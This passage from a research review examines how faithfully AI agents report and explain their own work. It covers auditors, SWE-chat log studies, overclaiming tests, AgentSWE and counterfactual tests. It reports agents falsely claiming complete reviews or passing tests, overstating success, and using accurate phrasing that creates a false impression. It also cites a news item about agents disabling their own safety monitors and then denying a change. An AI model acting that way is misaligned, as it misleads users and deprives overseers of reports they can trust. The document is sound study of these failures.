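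This shows that the models' internal numbers contain useful information that their answers don't reflect. It doesn't establish that the models "know" which step was decisive, because the researchers used labelled steps to train the probes and choose the locator heads. Both could have picked up regularities such as where errors usually occur or how an agent words them. Xu and Gao's classifier, which doesn't use a language model, found injected errors from wording alone.

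The result also can't explain why stronger judges fail, because the researchers had no access to the internal workings of the commercial models. Those models already gave better answers than the small models' probes did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on the short logs and Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on the long ones, both higher than any probe's score.

### An auditor that reads the agents' reports

The judges discussed so far read records of what the agents did, but when each agent belongs to a different company, an investigator may have only the reports the agents filed. Arslan tested this situation with a simulated supply chain of six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record.

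Each agent could see only what its own company's tools provided. It reported whether it was raising an alarm, what kind of problem it had found, and at which step it suspected the fault had entered, and it added its evidence in free text. A separate model, the auditor, then had to name the step where the fault entered.

In the main results, the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and the auditor on Qwen3-30B. In 95% of episodes, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had proposed. But in 59.5% of episodes no agent had proposed the true origin, and in those episodes the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time. A random guess among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. When the auditor was given the original documents from the same episodes instead of the reports, it was right 60.3% of the time, so it could find many of these faults.

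Arslan then deleted only the clause in the reports that stated the suspected origin. The auditor still saw the alarms, the type of problem and the free text. The experiment also included chains of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Agents' model | True origin among the agents' suggestions? | Auditor right, full reports | Auditor right, clause deleted | Auditor right, original documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
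| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The clause did harm when the agents were wrong and helped when they were right. Whether to delete it therefore depends on how often they are wrong:

net change = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

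For the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, the gain is about 41 points and the loss about 15, so deleting the clause raises the auditor's overall accuracy if the agents miss the true origin in more than roughly 26% of episodes. They missed it in 59.5%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold is about 25% and the agents missed the origin in 27%, which explains why the auditor's overall accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

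The free text could still have revealed the answer after the clause was removed. On the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, the true step or the responsible company appeared in it in only 4 of the 5,864 episodes where the suggestions were wrong, and excluding those 4 did not change the result. On the Claude Haiku 4.5 chains, one or the other appeared in nearly a third of such episodes, and excluding them reduced the gain from 26.7 to 20.1 points.

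These analyses were exploratory. Arslan preregistered the hypothesis that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them worse at flagging faults, and that this effect would grow as more companies were involved. The data did not support it. The groups in the table depend on what the agents suggested, so the episodes in them may differ in other ways. The comparison within each row is more reliable because it uses the same episodes with and without the clause.

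New tests have also replicated the harmful effect of the clause. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the auditor, deleting wrong suggestions raised accuracy by 38.3 points on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 25.9 on the Claude Haiku 4.5 chains. Arslan fixed the protocols for two further replications before collecting their data. In the first, deletion raised GPT-5's accuracy by 23.1 and 8.5 points on the two kinds of chain and Claude Sonnet 5's by 39.0 and 30.5, so the wrong suggestions also affected stronger auditors. The second used the original auditor in a simulated software-delivery process, where the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points.

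Correct suggestions helped less consistently. On the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, deleting them lowered GPT-5's score by 30.0 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 17.5, but the losses on the Claude Haiku 4.5 chains were small enough to be due to chance. The software-delivery test showed no clear loss either. All of these environments were synthetic, and a real chain of companies might keep better or worse records.

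Arslan also tested the auditor on episodes with no fault, using instructions that allowed for that possibility. When no agent raised an alarm, the auditor never blamed anyone in 7,996 episodes. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Earlier instructions had told the auditor that a fault had occurred, and it accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3%, respectively, of the faultless episodes in which no agent raised an alarm.

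A judge who reads an agent's self-report before the log could be misled in the same way, so the judge's agreement with the report is poor evidence that the report is right.

### Using an observer as a standard

An observer is most useful as a baseline. If agents explain their own runs no more accurately than an observer with the same evidence, there is no sign that they have privileged access. The comparison is fair only if the observer sees everything the agent saw and has not read the agent's explanation. If the observer's log is incomplete, the agent could appear to have special knowledge of itself when it only had more evidence.

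However, an observer's verdict is a poor standard for marking an agent's answers. Suppose an agent always names the decisive step correctly, and a researcher marks its answers against a judge that is right 52% of the time. The agent will appear wrong in 48% of runs. Another agent that always blames the most visible error could get a higher mark, because judges tend to make that mistake too. Taking the majority answer from several judges doesn't solve this if they share that tendency.

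A judge could be used instead of replay if someone had first measured how often the two agree on similar runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp set this condition for any method that needs fewer resources. The measurement has to include natural failures, given how differently GPT-4.1 and the simple classifier did on the two kinds of failure.

An observer with a complete log is a much better standard for whether an action happened at all.

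## Which of its actions does an agent mention, and did they happen as described?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with the logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The 5,851 sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83% of the sessions, so the results apply mainly to one product.

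### How much of the work a report mentions

A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each closing report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Simple rules did the matching when a claim named a file or command, and a language model handled most of the rest. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

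It averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, which is where the figure of about one action in eleven comes from.

Most of this gap comes from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, even if one claim is "I updated all twelve settings files".

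Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of the list that is right with the share of the log that it covers. The average score was 0.202.

They describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 is not a simple fraction. Suppose a log contains 20 reads, 5 edits and 5 commands, and the model lists one read, two edits and one command. Everything on the list is right, but it covers only 4 of the 30 actions:

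F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.133 / (1 + 0.133) = 0.24

An average of 0.2 is therefore what one would expect from short reports, whether or not they are accurate.

In the reports, 62.7% of claims were about actions, 32.0% were about outcomes ("the bug is fixed") and 5.3% were about things the agent had not done. The results don't break omissions down by type of action, so it's unclear whether agents leave out reads more often than edits or deletions.

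A report that leaves things out also does little to predict whether a developer will have to correct the agent's work. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, though according to the abstract it did not depend on later correction.

### Reports that lean towards the plan

Many agents state a plan before they act, and their reports may match the plan more closely than what they did. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted the plan, the log and the report into sequences of steps, each labeled as one of six action types, such as reading, writing or executing. They compared pairs of sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

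Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (LCS of plan and log / steps in plan)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the log shows that it read, edited, read again and edited again. Two of the three planned steps happened in order, so divergence is 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.357 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan.

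The researchers call a report's drift towards the plan "repair":

repair = (LCS of report and plan / steps in report) − (LCS of report and log / steps in report)

If the agent reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, the plan contains both actions and the log contains only one, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it instead reports two edits, the plan contains only one and the log contains both, so repair is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

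Reports tended to lean more towards the plan the further the agent had departed from it (the rank correlation between repair score and divergence was 0.55). The median report was closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, but reports were usually closer to the plan when the agent had departed from it furthest. Overall, reports did not lean towards the plan, as the median repair score was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score.

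Part of the relationship between divergence and repair may come from the formulas, because both are calculated from the same plan and log. A planned step that never happened raises divergence, and also raises repair if the report mentions it for any reason. The relationship barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. A stronger check would pair each plan and log with a report from a different session and measure how much of the relationship remains.

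The researchers say they can't tell from their data what causes the drift. It could come from training that favours coherent stories, or from a habit of organising summaries around the plan. The drift also doesn't show that reports are wrong about outcomes. Still, a reader has reason to check the log for any step that appears in both the plan and the report, particularly a test that was due at the end.

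### The claim checker that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure how often reports describe things that did not happen. When their rules couldn't classify a claim, they used a language model to check whether the log supported it. To test the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its answers.

The model and the hand coding agreed on 56% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.185. The model accepted far too many claims, 67% compared with 36% in the hand coding.

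This rules out using the study to estimate how often agents report things they did not do. The method classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure. The hand-checked claims can't provide an estimate either, because the researchers drew them only from the harder cases and balanced them across the model's verdicts. The omission result is more reliable. A checker that is too generous counts too many references to the log, so the true share is, if anything, below one in eleven.

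The hand-checked cases include examples of unsupported claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log ended with a status check. A third said it had created a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), although it had only inspected an automated run and read some files. Other reports gave numbers that could not be confirmed from the log, such as 62 new tests.

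### What agents got wrong when users caught them

Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but they kept only cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They drew these from 1,221 cases that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting.

They compared each claim with the records rather than relying on the admission alone, and set aside 56 of the 395 claims because the records weren't enough to confirm or refute them. The other 339 fell into four categories.

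| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A rise from 6 to 14 to-do files, when four new files had made ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A suspected cause of silent audio, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

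The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result, but the pull request the user cared about was in somebody else's copy of the repository. Another agent raised a search tool's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the change had no effect.

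Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. Searching the log for the reported action would therefore miss most of these problems, so a reader would also need to check what the action achieved.

How the researchers found their cases probably affects these proportions. A user who restarts a program and sees the same error will complain, but few users will notice a wrong account of which file the agent edited first. This may be why invented actions are rare in their cases but prominent among the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand.

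The faulty explanations are the most relevant to what caused an outcome. In 25 claims, the agent presented a cause as established when the evidence did not isolate it. But most of these claims explained how software behaved rather than which of the agent's actions had caused an outcome.

### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. One researcher checked the claims in 435 work reports against the records, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

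The 37.24% figure is a share of reports from a random sample, while the 69.3% figure is a share of claims that a user had challenged and an agent had withdrawn. Multiplying them gives about 26%, but that is not a valid estimate of the share of reports that overstate success.

The share of reports with an unfaithful claim also tends to be higher than the share of claims that are unfaithful, because a report with more claims has more chances to contain one. The researchers later used the same annotations to score an automatic detector, and their published scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

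That is well below the 35.3% from the failed claim checker, even though both studies used SWE-chat and the checker was lenient. The studies applied different standards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for an action in the log that supported the claim. Yang and colleagues accepted normal side effects, such as an installation command creating a file, and did not call a claim unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. They left claims unresolved when evidence was missing.

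They also warn that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They chose one report per session, so each report in a session with many reports was less likely to be chosen. Unresolved claims don't count as unfaithful, which may make the figure too low.

### Agents that claim to have read every file

Reports are easier to check when the task has a plain factual test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and checked whether they had opened every file. The five tasks ranged from a security audit of 100 code files to a planning exercise with 519 documents. Each agent had instructions to say how it had scoped its review.

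The test was lenient because it counted a file as opened if the agent or one of its sub-agents received even one line that appeared in no other file. Every collection also fit within each commercial model's context window, so those models had room to read every file.

Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. For each of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final message and saved reports, along with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened, and classified what the agent had told the user.

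| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
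| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent left files unopened. Overall, agents admitted this in 19.6% of these runs, did not mention it in 27.5% and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. In the most extreme example the researchers give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

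Most models usually hid the gap or denied it, but they differed in which they did. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim and more often said nothing. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, the verdicts all agreed for 91% of runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or merely stayed silent, so the last two columns are less certain than the "admitted" column.

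Each collection contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. Whether an agent admits a gap is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its review, but users who read the admission know not to treat the review as complete.

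In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of sub-agents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because more reviews were complete. Some of the remaining false claims may also be mistakes, if the main agent did not know what its sub-agents had skipped.

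In the main experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9% of all runs. This is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found, but only by coincidence. Smyth and colleagues looked for one kind of false claim, and they designed large, tedious tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce it. They also missed some overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of the lines, but they counted the run as complete because it had opened every file.

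### Completion claims in AgentSWE

A stricter standard for calling a report unsupported gives lower rates of unsupported reports. *AgentSWE*, in which coding agents build or improve other agents, counted a final report as unsupported only if the builder's own records contradicted it. A report did not count as unsupported just because the finished product later failed on new cases.

Of the 61 final reports, 40 claimed that the work was complete, and records contradicted nine of these (about 22%). Six of the nine were among the 42 reports on agents built from scratch, and three were among the 19 on agents that the builder had to improve. Records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

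In one contradicted report, Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, a judge had scored both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

The finished agents also sometimes misreported their own work. In a third group of tasks, builders added features to existing products. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once when it had never applied it to the local files.

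### When leaving something out misleads

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. The harm from omitting an action depends on what the reader wrongly concludes and does as a result. Omitting a search that found nothing usually does no harm.

The invented database run shows why counting omissions is not enough. The agent took four actions before its report and mentioned only the deletion command, so its omission score is 0.75, which is better than the SWE-chat average. Also mentioning either the harmless count or the choice of the live database would improve the score to 0.5, but only mentioning the choice of database would tell the operator what went wrong.

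Whether an omission is a fault also depends on what the user asked for. Nobody in SWE-chat had asked for a list of every action, so a short report is not a fault in itself. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent that did not mention the unopened files failed to answer part of the question.

True statements can also create a false impression. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed whether some payment software was ready for release and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was accurate, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one never opened 85 of the modules. Someone deciding whether to release the software would probably have assumed that the agent had read the code. The agent missed two of the four defects planted in the software.

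By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the largest unread group "the main gap". Its report also left out most of its actions, but readers could see from it where to look next.

Agents can also leave out too much to avoid being wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour omission. In the case of the missing tooltip on a chart button, the agent could have avoided its mistake by dropping the whole claim about seven updated locations, but then the user would not have learned about the real updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that tests of reporting should compare overstated, faithful and over-cautious reports of the same work.

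### Error, overstatement and deception

The report of 14 to-do files looks like a simple error, since the agent had created the four new files it described but got the total wrong. An overstatement claims more than the evidence supports. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should "start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt.

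Deception, in the ordinary sense, also requires an intent to make the listener believe something false, which none of these studies measures. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent so that they can check it against the log.

Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs, but its own record showed that it had opened one. The model had access to that record, so the claim is hard to excuse as ignorance. But it may have written the claim without drawing on the record, because a finished review normally ends with that sort of sentence.

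Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways that training could produce such claims. Graders may have been unable to see whether the work was complete, and so rewarded reports that sounded complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it. In either case, an agent could regularly make false claims without planning to deceive, but the user would be just as misled.

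All nine contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* claimed that the work was complete. This suggests a bias towards success, because agents that were merely careless should understate their work about as often as they overstate it. However, one of the nine also understated a result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one had scored 36 and 22. The same report left out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse.

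Another of the *AgentSWE* cases may be an honest mix-up. GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made in a later version of its program, but the benchmark automatically delivers the best-scoring version, which was an earlier one without those improvements.

An agent's flat denial of something it did is harder to explain as a loose summary. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had made a change and then told a programmer it had not. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

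## How is it measured whether a cited cause was a real one?

A tester can't confirm from a log that an action had the effect an agent claims, and has to change something and see whether the result changes. Researchers have built several tests on this idea, but most examine a language model's explanation of a single answer, such as why it predicted that a patient has heart disease, rather than an agent's account of a long series of actions.

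Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two properties that such tests can measure. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes how the model reached its decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depended on the explanation. A decision can depend only on text written before it, so an agent's closing report can be tested only for explanatory faithfulness.

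### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues published a test in which the tester inserts a word into a question, asks the model again and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the word.

In an example from Siegel and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building implied that the man was outdoors. At first it gave a probability close to 100% that the text did not settle this. When "the building" became "the greyish building", it put the probability that the man was outdoors at 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the colour. Testers have to measure a word's influence because few people would have guessed that "greyish" mattered.

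Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe each such trial with two yes-or-no facts. Influence is whether the added factor changed the decision, and mention is whether the explanation cites it. This gives four possible results:

- a: the factor had influence and the explanation mentions it;
- b: it had influence and the explanation does not mention it;
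- c: it had no influence and the explanation mentions it anyway;
- d: it had no influence and the explanation does not mention it.

The 2023 test uses only the first two and calculates a / (a + b). A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because it then mentions every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose the phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, or Phi-CCT, which measures the correlation between influence and mention over all the trials:

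phi = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

A model scores 1 if it mentions exactly the factors that changed its answers, about 0 if it mentions those factors no more often than others, and below 0 if it mentions them less often.

Siegel and colleagues ran 75 models on three sets of questions, with 20,000 inserted words for each set. Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and models that answered more questions correctly were more faithful too. Cheah and colleagues, who train models to do better on this test, found that two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, scored near zero before this training.

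The test counts a mention if the inserted word, or another form of it, appears anywhere in the explanation, even if the model only copied a phrase without claiming that it mattered. The inserted words are also all adjectives and adverbs, and Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to mention only those. They add that they used ordinary common-sense questions, where a model that answers correctly has little incentive to hide how it decided. The results may not hold where the real reason is one people would disapprove of.

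### The same test for an agent's actions

To apply this measure to an agent, the tester tests an action instead of an inserted word. The tester replays the original run without the action and blocks any later attempt to do the same thing. The action had influence if this changes the outcome, and it counts as mentioned if the agent cited it as a cause in its account of the original run. The tester must collect that account before any replay, repeat each replay, and decide in advance how large a change in the outcome counts.

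Suppose a tester does this for 100 actions. The numbers are invented.

| | Agent cited it | Agent did not cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced the outcome | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not influence it | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of influential actions that the agent cited, and precision is the share of cited actions that were influential:

recall = 12 / 20 = 0.60

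precision = 12 / 30 = 0.40

phi = (12 × 62 − 8 × 18) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70) = 600 / 1,833 = 0.33

The agent found most of the causes, but more than half of the actions it cited made no difference to the outcome. It still did better than chance, based on a comparison with three agents that had no information about causes.

| Actions the agent cites | Recall | Precision | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 in the first table | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
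| All 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30 at random, on average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 |

An agent that cites everything has perfect recall, but its operator learns nothing. One action in five mattered before the operator read the account, and one in five of the cited actions mattered afterwards. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero when an agent cites everything or nothing. Cheah and colleagues treat both cases as a correlation of zero.)

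Phi's own weakness is that it depends on what share of the actions were influential. In the table, the agent cited 60% of the influential actions and 22.5% of the others. If it kept to those rates in runs where only 2 actions in 100 mattered, its phi would fall from 0.33 to 0.12, because false alarms would far outnumber correct citations. Siegel and colleagues had this problem with their word insertions. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answers, and the model looked more faithful when they asked it to be concise, mainly because it then mentioned fewer words that didn't matter.

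Their alternative, F-AUROC, removes this effect. They ask for explanations under five different instructions about length, and for each one they plot the share of influential factors mentioned against the share of non-influential factors mentioned. The score is the area under the outer edge of these points, from 0.5 for no information to 1 for a perfect account. With only one account to plot, the agent in the table would score 0.69 whether 2 or 20 of every 100 actions mattered.

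A more basic difficulty is that the score depends on the kind of replay. Steps 2 to 4 of the invented database run were opening the live database, counting the records and running the deletion, and of these the report cited only the deletion. If the tester withholds each action, steps 2 and 4 both have influence, and the report's phi over these three steps is 0.5. If the tester resamples each action instead, only step 2 has influence, and phi is −0.5. The choice of replay alone reverses the sign, though three actions are too few for either number to mean much.

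Even with the right replay, a helpful account and an unhelpful one can get the same phi. Under withholding, "I opened the live database" would also have scored 0.5, though it answers the operator's question and the actual report doesn't. When the outcome is overdetermined, an agent that correctly cited both deletions would score no better than one that cited two harmless searches.

Identifying which actions an agent has cited also takes more than a word search, since "I updated the settings files" may refer to one edit or twelve. The replays are a lot of work too, because running 20 for each of 100 actions means 2,000 partial runs.

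### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

A second approach tests whether reading a model's explanation of a decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases, as a correct explanation should. This test, which researchers call simulatability, ignores individual words.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models' explanations of their answers help predict how they answer similar questions. The models included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which their makers have since replaced. Most of the questions came from real datasets about patients, employees and bank customers, and the rest were moral dilemmas. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. The researchers then picked another patient from the same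 data who differed in at most two features. A second model saw the first model's answer and guessed what it would say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

Five predictors did this for 7,000 pairs of questions. The researchers scored the results with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

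The division accounts for how much room predictors had to improve. If they are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The absolute gain was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family and tended to do better within Gemma 3, but the researchers found no clear trend among the commercial models. They suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. This may be why Siegel and colleagues, who tested mostly fairly small models, saw a more consistent improvement with size.

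NSG varied a good deal by type of question. Across all the models, it was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men but went against the principle it had cited.

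The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models for which they give figures. Some of these errors may come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from its explanations. To measure this effect, the researchers asked two models the same questions many times. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 77.8%, whereas its explanations gave 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from a perfect score, and about a seventh of gemma-3-27B's.

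For the database agent, one could tell a predictor that the agent had opened the live database, then ask what the agent would do if the settings file listed the test database first. If the agent had explained that it simply took the first entry, the predictor would expect it to open the test database, and a replay could show whether that prediction was right. NSG therefore suits questions about why an agent made a choice, but it doesn't show whether the choice caused the outcome. The researchers also say that extending NSG from simple classifications to free text remains an open problem.

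An explanation can also improve predictions without naming the right factor. If a model sounds hesitant, a predictor may guess that a small change will reverse its decision, whatever reason it gave. Any sensible explanation might also help a predictor, even one from a different model. The researchers checked this by swapping explanations between models.

### Can the model say what would have changed its answer?

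A model can also explain a decision by describing a case in which it would have decided differently. If asked why it considers a man at high risk of heart disease, it might reply that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. This is a claim about how the model would behave, so a tester can check it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and simplified data on incomes, house prices and heart disease. They checked whether each alteration was valid, meaning that it changed the model's answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller alteration would have changed it. Minimality matters because a drastic alteration nearly always changes the answer, so it reveals little.

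Their data sets contained every possible combination of a few features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases in each. The researchers could therefore get the model's answer to every case and find the nearest one with a different answer. They measured how far the model had overshot it:

excess distance = distance to the model's altered case − distance to the nearest case with a different answer

A distance of 1 spans the whole data set. When the researchers simply asked for a case that would change the answer, OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

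The models were then told to make the smallest change that would work, and most of them changed too little. On the income questions, their changes altered the answer 36% of the time on average, down from 97%. Across all three data sets, the models found the smallest change that worked only 14.9% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any of them.

A likely explanation for the failures is that the models have poor knowledge of their own behaviour. Inconsistent answers do not seem to be the cause. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the alterations that had failed at first failed under every wording. The models could also calculate the distances.

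Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used text instead of tables. Ten models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences so as to change their own answers about them. The researchers scored faithfulness by the flip rate:

flip rate = edits that changed the model's answer / all edits

In the text study, each doubling of a model's size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, whereas the 2025 study had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The range of model sizes helps reconcile the two results, since the text study included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while the smallest open model in the 2025 study had 27 billion. The studies also judged edits by different standards. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit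 preserved, but they could not check whether it was the smallest edit that would have worked, because nobody can list every possible edit to ordinary text.

In one variation, the researchers had the model identify the key evidence for its answer before editing that evidence. The edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but they changed the model's answer less often. The extra step made the explanations seem more reasonable to people, but it also made them less accurate about the model. An operator could get the same result by telling an agent to list its evidence before explaining a failure.

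An agent's counterfactuals can fail in both ways too. The database agent could say that the customer records would have survived if it had had no database access. That is valid, but useless to an operator who needed a deletion done. The agent could instead say that a comment in the settings file would have made it choose correctly. That would be much more useful, but a replay with the comment added might end in the same loss.

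### Hints and edited reasoning

Some of the best-known evidence that models misreport their reasons comes from tests that add hints to prompts. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints that biased models towards particular answers, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. The explanations often misrepresented why the models had answered as they did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to models that reason at length.

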